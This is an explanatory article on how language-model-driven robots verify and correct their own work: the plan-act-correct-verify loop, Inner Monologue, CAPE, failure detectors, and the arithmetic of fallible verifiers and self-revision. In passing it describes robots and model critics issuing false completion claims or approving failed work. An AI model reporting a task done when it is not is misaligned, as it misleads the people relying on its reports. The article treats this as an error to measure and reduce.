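# How robots run by language models check and correct their own work without an oracle or simulator

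## The loop, and what it means to run it without an oracle

Some robots take instructions in ordinary language. A language model, or a vision-language model that also takes camera images, breaks the instruction into parts and picks skills such as "go to the counter" or "pick up the tomato" from a list. Each skill is a high-level action that separate control software turns into motor movements. The only evidence the model gets of whether a command worked is therefore the feedback that comes afterwards, which may be a new image, a reading from the gripper, or a message from another program.

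Suppose someone tells a robot run by a language model to put the groceries in the fridge. From the doorway, its camera shows a tomato and a lettuce on the counter. The model could plan the whole job at once: go to the tomato, pick it up, go to the fridge, put it in, then do the same for the lettuce. This plan is sensible but will probably fail. The robot may stop too far from the tomato to reach it, or drop it. The fridge is shut, and the plan doesn't include opening it. The plan also leaves out a loaf of bread behind the toaster, which the camera can't see from the doorway. If the robot carries on despite these problems, it will reach the closed fridge empty-handed and stop at the end of the plan as if it had put the groceries away.

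In open-loop execution, a robot carries out commands fixed in advance, and nothing it observes changes them. In closed-loop execution, the robot looks after it acts, and what it sees can change its next action. *Towards Agentic Robots*, a survey by Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a robot that pulls on a drawer, looks at it, and then either reaches inside or pulls again. Most real systems mix the two. The *Evaluation and Rules* of the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in simulated household chores, allow a robot to run a short burst of actions open-loop before it takes in a new observation. Similarly, a motor controller can correct the robot's joint angles many times a second while the higher-level plan stays the same even if the robot drops a tomato.

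### The four steps

The name plan-act-correct-verify comes from *LLaMAR* (Morrison Orozco, Navak and colleagues, 2024), which also uses the groceries as its example. In the planning step, the model proposes subtasks, which are parts of the job that can be complete or incomplete, such as "the lettuce is in the fridge". In the acting step, it chooses a high-level action that should advance one of them. If the action fails, the model looks for the reason in the correcting step and proposes a remedy, such as moving closer if the tomato was out of reach. In the verifying step, it judges which subtasks are now complete and takes them off the list. The cycle repeats with fresh observations until no subtask is left or the robot runs out of time.

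Correcting and verifying need different evidence. An action-level check tests whether one action had its intended result, such as whether the gripper is holding something after a grasp. A task-level check tests whether the robot has reached the whole goal. A robot can pass every action-level check and still put the wrong vegetable in the fridge. It can also fail three grasps and still complete the task. If the robot reports that the task is done when it isn't, it has made a false completion claim. A verifier is any component that performs either kind of check, whether it is a large model that analyzes a photograph or a few lines of code that read the gripper's width.

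All four steps have to work under partial observability, which means that at any moment the sensors pick up only some of the facts that decide whether an action will work or whether the task is finished. The camera covers only what is in front of it, and cupboard doors, other objects and the robot's own arm can block part of that view. A clear image of an empty counter cannot show that all the groceries are away, because a bag may still be in the hall. A single image also doesn't always show how far the work has got, since a shut fridge looks the same before the first tomato goes in as it does after the last. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026), which describes the second-placed entry in the 2026 contest, lists among the difficulties of household work that similar views can call for different actions at different stages. That entry gives its policy a history and an estimate of progress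 to tell such views apart.

### What counts as an oracle

A robot could avoid much of this difficulty if something simply told it the truth. An oracle is any source that gives the robot a true fact about the world or the task which its own sensors did not establish. A person who calls out "you dropped it" is an oracle. In research the source is more often a simulator, a program that holds the exact state of every object in an artificial kitchen. Facts taken from that hidden state are privileged information, and they reach robots in several forms:

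- A checker for the whole goal reads the hidden state and reports whether the task is finished, which settles when to stop.
- A checker for each subtask does the same for "the lettuce is in the fridge". Morrison Orozco and colleagues report that earlier multi-robot planners took their feedback on subtasks from predefined conditions of this sort.
- An action-success signal is a yes-or-no message after each high-level action, sometimes with a reason. The benchmark EmbodiedBench supplies one in text, as *EmbodiExp* (2026) describes.
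- A list of objects or positions from hidden state spares the robot the search. The team behind *SayNav* (2023), a navigation system, ran it both with a scene map built from true locations and with one built from visual observations. Under the 2025 edition of the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Evaluation and Rules*, teams could enter a separate track and query the simulator for the poses of target objects.
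- A filter of feasible actions strikes from the menu whatever would not work. The multi-robot planner CoELA originally had such a filter. If "put the tomato in the fridge" is missing from the menu, the model can infer that something is in the way.
- A simulator used to try plans in advance reveals a bad plan before the robot moves. SayPlan, according to *VeriGraph* (2024), starts from an existing three-dimensional map of the scene and checks the language model's plans in a simulator built on that map.

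Whether a message counts as an oracle's depends on how it was produced, not on its wording. "The grasp failed" is an oracle's message if a simulator derives it from the object's true position, but not if the robot infers it from its own sensors. The instructions for *OpenRUA* (2026), a system in which an agent operates a robot through commands and sensor readings, tell the agent to re-read the relevant sensor after every command and compare the reading with what it intended. After a grasp, the agent checks the gap between the fingers, because fingers that have closed completely hold nothing. This check relies on proprioception, the robot's reading of its own body.

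*PerceptTwin* (Gauthier, Morin and Paull, 2026) is a borderline case because it uses a simulator, but builds it automatically from the robot's own map of a room. It runs the language model's plan in the simulator before the robot attempts it. Fixed rules catch impossible steps, such as picking something up with a full hand, and a second language model judges the result. Plan success rose by about 39% on average across three versions of GPT-5. Since everything specific to the room comes from the robot's perception, the simulator adds no independent information about the room and repeats the robot's mistakes. If the map leaves out the loaf behind the toaster, a plan that omits the loaf will pass.

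Researchers can test a robot in a simulator without letting its loop read the simulator's hidden state. In the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, for example, the robot receives colour images, depth and proprioception during evaluation, but the rules bar it from receiving object states, target positions, true outlines of objects and its own global position. The organisers use this hidden information for scoring. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), another account of an entry, reports that an episode scores 1 if every goal condition holds at the end, and otherwise scores the fraction that hold. Teams may also train a policy on the hidden information, as long as the policy runs without it during evaluation.

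Tests that withhold all outside feedback are less common. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares its benchmark, VIGIL, with ten earlier ones and reports that all ten gave the agent some external confirmation of progress, completion or action success. VIGIL gives none, and uses the hidden state only to score the episode.

Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) point out in *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 verifiers for robots, that checking a goal condition such as "the tomato is inside the fridge" requires the tomato's exact position. A physics engine reports that position exactly, while perception only estimates it. A loop that depends on the exact position therefore cannot run in a real kitchen, where the robot has to use a verifier that is sometimes wrong.

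### What a fallible check is worth

A verifier can be wrong in two ways. It can accept something that failed, which is a missed failure, or reject something that succeeded, which is a false alarm. Much of the literature says "false positive", but that term is ambiguous. Wan and colleagues use it for a missed failure and, when they describe failure detectors, for a false alarm. Even strong models miss failures. Wan and colleagues' survey cites a finding that leading multimodal models called a failed drawer-opening a success, on tasks that people judge easily. In assembly trials that Qin and colleagues describe, eight failures remained after an agent joined the system. Three of them involved a screw driven only part of the way, which both the learned robot policy and the agent supervising it had judged complete.

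How much damage do such errors do when the robot can always try again? Let p be the chance that one attempt at a step succeeds. Let f be the false-alarm rate, the share of successful attempts that the verifier rejects, and m the missed-failure rate, the share of failed attempts that it accepts. The robot tries, checks, and tries again until the verifier accepts. An attempt succeeds and passes with probability p(1 − f), and it fails and passes with probability (1 − p)m. Every other outcome is a rejection, which sends the robot back to the same starting point and so leaves the balance between good and bad acceptances unchanged. The chance that an accepted step is truly done is therefore the good acceptances as a share of all acceptances:

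p(1 − f) / (p(1 − f) + (1 − p)m)

In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) proves the same formula for language models that generate many answers and submit one that a verifier has accepted. Iyengar calls the value it gives a precision ceiling because more attempts bring the success rate closer to it but never past it.

The table shows what happens as the verifier's missed-failure rate changes, if the action works 80% of the time and the verifier's false-alarm rate is 10%.

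| Check on each step | One step truly done | Ten steps in a row | Average attempts per step | Rejections that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 11% | 1 | none |
| m = 0.8 | 82% | 13% | 1.14 | 67% |
| m = 0.3 | 92% | 45% | 1.28 | 36% |
| m = 0.1 | 97% | 76% | 1.35 | 31% |

A verifier that recognises 90% of successes but misses 80% of failures is almost worthless here, because its acceptance barely changes the odds that the step succeeded. Before the check, those odds are 4 to 1. An acceptance multiplies them by (1 − f)/m, where f is the share of successes the verifier rejects (0.1 in this case) and m is the share of failures it misses. The multiplier is 3 when m is 0.3 but only 1.125 when m is 0.8. At m = 0.9 it is exactly 1, because the verifier then accepts failures as often as successes.

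False alarms matter less than missed failures in this calculation. With m at 0.3, removing every false alarm would raise the ten-step figure from 45% to 49%, whereas cutting m to 0.1 would raise it to 76%. A single accuracy score can rank verifiers in the wrong order. In this example, a verifier that accepts everything is right 80% of the time but is no better than having no verifier, while the one with m = 0.8 is right only 76% of the time but helps a little. Wan and colleagues ask researchers to report the two error rates separately.

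The formula assumes that each try is independent of the last and that a try does no damage, but real robots violate both assumptions.

Repeated attempts are not independent, because a tomato out of reach stays out of reach however often the robot closes its fingers. In Iyengar's example from mathematics, the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them within ten tries, but it solves only 61% because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Suppose the robot's 80% success rate similarly comes from an action that always works in four situations out of five and never works in the fifth. Unlimited retrying then adds nothing. In the fifth situation the robot keeps failing until the verifier wrongly accepts a failure, so the step is truly done 80% of the time whatever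 the value of m. Even with a limit of three tries, a verifier with m = 0.3 has a 66% chance of accepting a failure in that situation. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports this pattern in code generation, where a few attempts solve the easy tasks and false acceptances are more likely among the hard ones that remain.

The verifier's errors repeat as well. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics test were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. If a robot's arm blocks the camera's view of the fridge shelf, it will probably block it again on the next try, and checking the same image a second time helps little. If the verifier instead rejects the same hopeless attempt every time, the robot gets stuck, which wastes time but doesn't produce a false claim of success.

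Qin and colleagues note that the robot seldom gets its original scene back after a failure, because it may have pushed things out of place or stopped midway through a step. Some systems continue from the altered scene, and others try to restore it first. Wan and colleagues add that one wrong action can ruin the task or break the hardware. Suppose half of all failed attempts leave the step impossible to finish, as when an egg rolls off the counter. With f at 0.1 and m at 0.3, the chance that a step is truly done falls from 92% to 85%, and the chance of completing ten steps in a row falls from 45% to 19%.

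Damage also makes false alarms more serious. The formula allows for a robot that redoes a finished step and fails the second time, but it assumes that the robot can then try again from a clean start. In the table's m = 0.8 row, two in three rejections concern a step that was already done. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the trade-off for language models answering questions. A retry can repair a wrong answer or break a right one, so retrying helps only if it repairs more answers than it breaks. In that experiment, replacing every flagged answer produced a net gain of 8 correct answers out of 1,319 questions, too few to distinguish from chance. A robot faces the same trade-off each time it takes a tomato back out of the fridge to make sure the step was done.

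For these reasons, a working loop needs a rule for giving up. Qin and colleagues describe systems that stop after a fixed number of tries, systems that hand over to a person, and a grasping loop that retries only when the gripper is empty. If attempts are independent, a limit of three tries lowers a step's success rate only slightly, from 92% to 91% at m = 0.3.

The ten-step figures also simplify by treating the steps as independent, when in a kitchen they are linked. If a door stays shut at step three, the robot will fail with the tomato at step four. But hitting the door may also be the first sign that step three failed, and a robot that is still checking its work can go back and open it.

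## Inner Monologue and CAPE: replanning from reported failures

By 2022 language models could write plausible plans for household tasks, but they often got no feedback on whether a plan was working. For example, SayCan, a Google system from that year, scored every skill the robot had before each step. The score combined the language model's estimate of how well the skill suited the instruction with a learned estimate of how likely the skill was to work from the robot's current position. The robot ran the highest-scoring skill, and the system added that skill to the prompt and repeated the scoring until "done" ranked first. If the robot dropped a sponge on the way, the prompt still listed "pick up the sponge" as a step taken.

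### Inner Monologue: feedback as text

Inner Monologue, introduced in 2022 by Wenlong Huang, Fei Xia and colleagues at Google, supplies the missing information as text in the language model's prompt. The model needs no extra training. Given an instruction and a few worked examples, it picks a skill for the robot to try. Another program or a person then describes the outcome in a short line, such as that the action failed or that a can and a bottle are on the table. The system adds this line beneath the skill, and the model continues the text by picking the next skill. The model receives no images, so all its information about the room comes from this growing transcript, which gives the system its name.

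Huang and colleagues tested several kinds of feedback. Success detection indicates whether an action succeeded. Passive scene description is supplied without a request and lists the objects in view or the completed subtasks. In active scene description, the model generates a question, such as whether the drink is in the drawer, and a person answers it. People could also answer questions about what they wanted or change the instruction partway through the task.

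The source of this feedback differed from one test domain to the next:

| Test domain | Success detection | Scene description |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated arm with blocks and bowls | Scripts | Scripts that list objects and completed subtasks |
| Real arm at a table | Rules applied to an object detector's output | The same detector's list of objects |
| Mobile robot in a real kitchen | An image classifier trained for the purpose | A person |

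In the simulation, the team added random noise to the camera images and the arm's movements. When the task was to put blocks into bowls of the same colour, the planner succeeded in 56% of trials if given only a list of objects. Adding success detection raised this to 70%, and adding a description of completed subtasks instead of success detection raised it to 82%.

The real arm stacked blocks and sorted fruit from bottles, again with noise added to its movements. A planner that received only one list of objects, at the start, succeeded 20% of the time. Updating the list after every action raised this to 45%, adding success detection without updates raised it to 40%, and using both raised it to 90%. The two kinds of feedback provide different information, since success detection can show the planner that a grasp failed and should be retried, but not that a bottle has come into view from behind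 another.

In the kitchen, SayCan without feedback completed 30.8% of its tasks. Success detection raised the figure to 48.7%, and adding a person's descriptions of the objects raised it to 60.4%. These totals include both ordinary trials and trials in which a person deliberately interfered with the robot's work. Under interference, SayCan without feedback completed at most 12.5% of the tasks in any group, because it could not detect that a step needed repeating. With both kinds of feedback, it completed between 33% and 75% of the tasks in those groups.

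The best kitchen result therefore depended on an oracle, the person describing the scene. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that several of their tests relied on people or scripts for such feedback. The tabletop result is better evidence for a robot working alone, because both kinds of feedback came from its own camera. But the two tasks were simple, and when random noise made a grasp miss, trying again could succeed. The feedback also didn't always change the plan, and the planner sometimes proposed skills for objects that weren't in the scene.

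### CAPE: repairing the plan when an action can't work

Repeating an action achieves nothing if its precondition, a fact that must be true for the action to work, is false. *Planning with Large Language Models via Corrective Re-prompting*, a November 2022 workshop paper by Raman, Cohen and colleagues, addressed this case. They expanded the method into *CAPE* (Corrective Actions from Precondition Errors), which they presented at a robotics conference in 2024.

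CAPE builds a plan one step at a time. A language model writes the next step in free text, and a smaller model matches that text to the closest skill on the robot's list. A separate program then compares the skill's preconditions with the current state of the world and adds the step to the plan if they all hold. Otherwise, it adds an error message to the prompt, followed by "A correct step would be to", and the language model completes the sentence. The proposed correction has to pass the same check.

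One task, given to a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot with one arm, was to prepare for a run on a warm day. The model's first step was to walk to the shoes. The robot was sitting, so the check failed, and the prompt received the error "I am sitting down." The model then proposed standing up and walking to the shoes. Later, the robot was holding a cap in its only hand when the model proposed picking up an energy drink. After receiving this error, the model proposed putting the cap on the door. That produced another error because the robot wasn't near the door, so the model added a step to walk there.

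Raman and colleagues compared CAPE with three other planners. The first planned open-loop, without feedback. The second, re-sampling, received no error message and tried its next-best skills in turn until one passed the check. The third was SayCan with a perfect filter for feasible actions. Most tests took place in VirtualHome, a simulator of household activities, with 100 tasks in seven scenes.

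Of the open-loop plans, 73% could run to the end. Raman and colleagues found that in half of the 192 errors in those plans, the robot wasn't holding the object it was supposed to use. With CAPE, 96% to 99% of plans could run to the end, depending on the version. Re-sampling reached 76% and needed more than seven corrections per plan, compared with about one for most versions of CAPE.

A robot may be able to run a plan that is still wrong. All of SayCan's plans could run, but people judged only 29% of them correct. They judged at most half of CAPE's plans correct. Raman and colleagues explain that filtering for feasible actions can lead the planner to choose whatever is possible now instead of the step that would remove the obstacle.

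In the workshop paper's grocery example, the model plans to open the fridge and put the groceries in it, but the robot isn't holding them. After the error message, the model has the robot fetch the groceries and put them in a "folder", apparently a slip in matching words to objects. The simulator rejects that too, and the corrected plan ends with the groceries in the pantry. This plan fixes every reported error, but it leaves the fridge open and puts anything that needed to stay cold in the wrong place. The check misses both mistakes because no precondition covers them.

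### How much the error message says

CAPE's prompts came in three levels of detail. The shortest indicated only that the task had failed. The next repeated the failed action and its object, as in "I cannot put the cereal in the pantry", so the model had to infer why. The most detailed added the unmet precondition, for instance that the robot wasn't holding the cereal. Another version also included three examples of errors with their corrections.

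| What the model received after an error | Plans judged correct, VirtualHome | Errors resolved, VirtualHome | Plans judged correct, Spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message (re-sampling) | 38.9% | 4% | 13.3% |
| Failure only | 41.1% | 26% | 18.3% |
| Failed action and object | 42.2% | 33% | 20.0% |
| Unmet precondition as well | 42.6% | 42% | 31.7% |
| Unmet precondition and three examples | 47.0% | 64% | 45.0% |

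An error counts as resolved if the plan gets past the failed step before the next error. More detailed error messages clearly helped resolve errors, but they had much less effect on whether whole plans in VirtualHome were correct. The percentages of correct plans there are all multiples of 1/270, which fits five raters judging each of 54 plans. If so, the gap between announcing a failure and naming its cause is four ratings out of 270. Changing the rule that matched the model's words to skills helped more, raising the percentage of correct plans from 42.6% to 48.5% with the same error message. The highest percentage in VirtualHome, 49.6%, came from combining this rule with the three examples.

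The effect was larger in the workshop paper, where naming the cause raised the share of correct plans from about 30% to 42% on 88 tasks. The later study used different tasks, and crowd workers rather than four experimenters rated the plans, so the two figures aren't directly comparable and the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

On Spot, naming the cause of a failure helped more, although the test covered only six tasks in two rooms. Raters judged 50% of the best version's plans correct, against 28% of SayCan's. Raman and colleagues report this as a 76% improvement, which is relative to SayCan's score. The raters read each plan as text, up to the point where it could no longer run, and judged whether it would achieve the goal, so the score doesn't measure how often the robot physically finished the task.

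Telling the model which action and object had failed added little, probably because the model had just proposed that action itself. The unmet precondition was new information. *LEAF* (2026) shows the same difference on a larger scale with recent models. Agents retried failed robot tasks with different amounts of help, and each of the eight tasks contained a hidden physical obstacle. Claude Opus 5.5 recovered in 43% of cases when told only that it had failed, 53% when also told how far it was from the goal, and 93% when told the physical cause. Learning the cause raised GPT-6 Astra's recovery rate from 29% to 71%.

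Telling Opus 5.5 the repair as well as the cause lowered its rate to 83%. The experiment's logs suggest this is because agents that knew only the cause made their own plan and adjusted it to what they saw and felt along the way. An evaluator that already knew about the obstacle provided all this help, so the figures measure how much a correct diagnosis helps, not how often a robot can produce one.

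*From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026), on language models that plan for systems with several physical components, also found that telling the model only that an error had occurred wasn't enough. The version that gave only this message had the second-lowest success rate of the four tested, while the version with detailed feedback had the highest with all three language models.

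The benefit of detailed feedback also depends on when the mistake happened. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), agents revised a robot's program after watching it fail. Reports on each skill helped when an early error, such as a perception mistake, caused a failure several steps later. They helped less when the final scene showed the problem, such as a syringe lying across the opening of its container.

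*Seeing Is Not Planning* (2026), however, found that naming the type and location of an error did not help models repair their answers to planning puzzles. They succeeded 35.4% of the time with those details and 36.1% with a bare failure message. Pictures of the failure raised success to 39.6%, but fresh attempts did about as well for the same amount of computation. The pictures did help models find the fault. Models removed it in 175 of 417 first revisions, but 132 of those 175 then failed somewhere else. CAPE's message likewise concerns one broken precondition, so it may be enough to fix a step but not a plan with several faults.

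### Who noticed the failure

CAPE shows only that a language model can use a correct report of failure, not that it can notice a failure itself. In VirtualHome, the simulator checked the preconditions against its own exact state, which is privileged information. The workshop paper explicitly assumes that the robot can tell whether an action is possible. On Spot, a program outside the language model checked preconditions that the researchers had supplied.

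Raman and colleagues also assumed that every skill worked perfectly once its preconditions held. CAPE could therefore respond to a robot that was sitting when it needed to walk, but it had no way to detect that the arm had dropped the cap. Mistakes in the checking might also reduce the share of correct plans. When the researchers made SayCan's perfect filter wrong 6% of the time, SayCan's share fell from 29% to 23% in VirtualHome and from 28% to 17% on Spot. They didn't report a similar test of CAPE with false error messages.

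In Inner Monologue's real tabletop trials, the robot detected failures with an object detector and a few rules, not with its language model. In the kitchen, a trained classifier judged success from images. Inner Monologue therefore shows that a robot can sometimes detect its own failures well enough to benefit, but it doesn't show that the planning model can detect them, or how well the detectors would work on other tasks.

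*PaLM-E* (2023) describes Google's next step, which was to give both jobs to one vision-language model. After the robot attempted a skill, the researchers showed the model an image and asked whether the skill had succeeded. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of detections that are right with the share of real cases detected. PaLM-E scored 0.91, compared with 0.65 and 0.89 for two earlier detectors built on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. A version of PaLM-E trained from scratch on the robot's data alone scored 0.54, so much of the ability came from general training on images and text.

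That result came from one kitchen robot, and PaLM-E had trained on data from the same setting. *FailBench* (2026) tested thirteen failure detectors on 2,197 robot attempts from fourteen sources. The best had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5. The detectors did best when an object had visibly moved, and did little better than guessing when success depended on fine physical contact. Recent general-purpose models did better than specialized detectors, but noticing failure remains a weak point.

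Research on reasoning in text had found a similar split. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding mistakes and correcting them separately. The models were poor at finding logical mistakes, even clear ones, but when the researchers supplied the location of a mistake, the models' corrections improved results on all five tasks. The location came from an oracle, as CAPE's error messages did in VirtualHome.

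CAPE's most detailed prompt includes the cause of the failure, but in *LERa* (2025) the model has to find the cause itself. A vision-language model takes the name of the failed action and a camera image, then describes the scene, identifies the cause and changes the plan. LERa replanned successfully in 15 of 18 trials. LLaMAR's corrector also looks for the cause in images, but LERa, like CAPE, still needs a separate signal that an action has failed.

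## Checking a plan before acting: language models as critics of their own plans

In Inner Monologue and CAPE, a language model changed its plan after something else reported a problem. A model can also check its own plan before the robot moves, rereading it and rewriting it if it finds a mistake. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction, because the model receives no new evidence before revising the plan. Catching a mistake at this stage takes only computing time, whereas a robot that acted on the same mistake in a kitchen could break a plate. Self-correction is difficult because the model has to find errors it has just made.

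### GPT-4 as its own critic

Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, tested whether GPT-4, one of the strongest models of the time, could improve its plans by critiquing them. They used Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a hand moves one block at a time to rearrange stacks of blocks. The prompts gave the rules, the starting position of every block and the goal. One instance of GPT-4 wrote a plan, and a second judged whether it was valid and explained any faults. If the second rejected the plan, the first tried again, until the second approved one or 15 rounds had passed. VAL, a conventional program that checks plans exactly, scored the result.

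GPT-4 solved 40 of 100 puzzles at the first attempt and 55 when it criticized its own plans. It solved 88 when VAL replaced it as the critic. As critic, GPT-4 accepted 54 of the 55 valid final plans, but it also accepted 38 of the 45 invalid ones, so only 59% of the plans it approved were valid. Valmeekam and colleagues add that the 15 extra successes with self-criticism may be partly due to the additional attempts.

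The figure of 38 out of 45 makes the critic look worse than it was. The loop stopped as soon as the critic approved a plan, so nearly all the final plans were ones it had approved. The average puzzle took 3.48 plans, so the critic also rejected about 256 plans in total. But it had several chances per puzzle to approve an invalid plan, and the search ended the first time it did.

The team also varied how much feedback the planner got from VAL. GPT-4 solved 74% of 50 puzzles when the feedback was only "valid" or "invalid". Adding the first error raised this to 86%, and listing every error didn't raise it further. Most of the gain therefore came from having a correct verdict, even without an explanation. A follow-up paper, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2025), likewise notes that simply prompting again with a sound verifier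 keeps most of the benefit of more elaborate arrangements.

These results are now history. Much stronger models have replaced GPT-4, and later researchers got far more out of the same loop.

### Checking every action in turn

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, describe experiments at Google DeepMind with models from 2024. The model first writes a plan, usually after seeing 16 solved examples. The system then prompts the same model to check the plan action by action. For each action, the model copies out the preconditions from the rules, checks them against the current state and writes down the resulting state. It then accepts or rejects the plan. If it rejects the plan, the system adds the plan and the critique to the prompt and the model tries again, up to ten times.

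In one example, the plan had the hand pick up block 2 three steps after putting block 3 on top of it. The model rejected the plan because it had written down that block 3 was on block 2. It also wrongly noted that block 2 wasn't on the table. The next two versions also failed their checks. The fourth passed and was valid, although its last two steps lifted a block and put it straight back.

The table gives the success rates of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Logistics puzzles involve routing packages by truck and plane, and Mini-grid puzzles involve finding keys and moving between rooms.

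| Puzzle | No critique | Self-critique | VAL as critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Logistics, harder | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| Mini-grid | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% |
| Mini-grid, harder | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% |

A majority vote of five critiques raised the first figure from 85.5% to 89.3%. On the same puzzles, self-critique raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%. A smaller model, Gemma 2 27B, improved modestly on Logistics but not on Blocksworld. Most of the remaining errors were invalid plans that the models accepted, since they very rarely rejected a valid plan.

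The instructions to the critic seem to explain much of the difference from 2023. Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of the critique prompt one after another and tested each version on 1,000 Blocksworld puzzles, where the first plans were right about 56% of the time. The full prompt, without voting or examples, raised the success rate to 79.5%. Removing the rules of the puzzle lowered it to 74.4%, and also removing the three-part procedure for each action lowered it to 64.0%. Once the instruction to verify each action was removed too, the rate fell to 57.5%, almost as low as before the critique.

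Gemini 1.5 Pro also gained very little with prompts from the earlier research group. On puzzles in ordinary English, it went from 18.5% to 19.2%, or from 20.3% to 29.7% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. With the same style of prompt but puzzles in a formal planning notation, it went from 39.2% to 65.0% with step-by-step reasoning. The weaker results in English are a reason for caution about robots, which usually get their instructions in ordinary English.

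A 2024 survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, offers a plausible explanation. It concludes that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it only in tasks that are exceptionally easy to check. Blocksworld becomes such a task when the model only has to compare one precondition with a written list of facts. Competition mathematics provides no such list, and in *The Self-Verification Cliff*, GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one right answer in eight attempts on 54.7% of problems but picked out a right answer on only 41.9%.

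More recent evidence is less encouraging. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reports tests of four models on problems that take 2 to 30 actions to solve. In most cases the plans violated preconditions and failed to reach the goal, and no prompting strategy or agent design fixed this across the models. The most expensive strategies cost 20 to 30 times as much without raising average success. The paper recommends separate validators that block impossible actions. Bohnet and colleagues' gains come from a few well-defined puzzles with complete rules, and adding a critic to a planner doesn't reliably reproduce them.

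### When revision helps

Like a retry, a revision can spoil something that was already right. Let A be the share of first plans that are right, c the share of wrong plans that revision fixes, and e the share of right plans that it spoils. After revision, the share of right plans is

A(1 − e) + (1 − A)c

The first term counts the right plans that survive, and the second counts the wrong plans that revision fixes. The total is greater than A only if (1 − A)c is greater than Ae, which gives the condition

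c / e > A / (1 − A)

At A = 0.8, right plans outnumber wrong ones four to one, so to raise accuracy, revision must fix wrong plans at more than four times the rate at which it spoils right ones. Reitich (2026) derives the same condition in *Correction and Corruption* and notes that the required ratio is 19 at A = 0.95. At that level, if revision spoils more than about 5% of right answers, accuracy falls even if it fixes every wrong one.

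Suppose a critic rejects 70% of wrong plans and 10% of right ones, and half of all rewritten plans are right. Each round of revision then corrects 35% of wrong plans (c = 0.35) and spoils 5% of right ones (e = 0.05), so c/e is 7. This critic raises a planner's success rate from 80% to 83%, but lowers a better planner's rate from 90% to 89%. If c and e stay the same in every round, repeated revision moves the success rate towards c/(c + e), or 87.5%, whether it starts above or below that.

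Missed failures did more damage in the earlier retry calculation, but revision can spoil a right plan only if the critic raises a false alarm and rejects it. This helps explain Bohnet and colleagues' results, since their critics rarely rejected valid plans and their planners started at 68% accuracy or lower, where the required ratio is at most about 2.

Most tests of the condition use questions with short answers instead of plans. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, asked 29 open-weight models to reconsider their answers to mathematics, reading and causal reasoning questions. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test. Three of Zhang's cases show how much the starting point matters:

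| Model and test | Right at first (A) | Wrong answers fixed (c) | Right answers spoiled (e) | c/e | Ratio needed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 1.8 | 0.2 | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, school mathematics | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 11.5 | 3.9 | +6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, yes-or-no reading questions | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 6.4 | 8.4 | −1.1 |

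The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still fell because it started with so many more right answers.

*Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng, 2026) tested the condition on seven models, using two sets of mathematics problems and one set of multi-step reasoning questions. Only models that changed fewer than 0.5% of their right answers to wrong ones avoided losing accuracy. o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini broke even. Others, including GPT-5, lost accuracy.

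Liu and Meng then changed the prompt for GPT-4o-mini so that it had to verify its answer before revising it. The share of right answers that the model changed to wrong ones fell from 2% to zero, and revision, which had lowered accuracy by 6.2 points, now raised it by 0.2. One round at 2% can lower accuracy by at most two points, so the original loss must have built up over repeated rounds. The new prompt prevented damage but barely improved the answers, and Liu and Meng suggest that fixing more errors probably requires further training. In Zhang's tests on reading questions, more forceful instructions to switch answers increased harmful changes more than helpful ones.

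The rates may also change from round to round. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models became worse at recognising right answers that stayed in the loop, although revision still fixed more answers than it broke. Li (2025), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are harder to correct. If that is right, c falls as models improve, while the condition requires a higher ratio.

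### Checks built for robot plans

Household robots often learn from records of people doing chores, and these records include people's mistakes. TEACh is a collection of such records from people who controlled a virtual robot in simulated homes. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025) used language models to clean up TEACh's action logs. A judge model, which receives only text, reads the goal and the list of actions, marks the actions to remove and names any missing steps. A second model then edits the list. The cycle repeats until the judge flags no more errors, up to a limit of five rounds.

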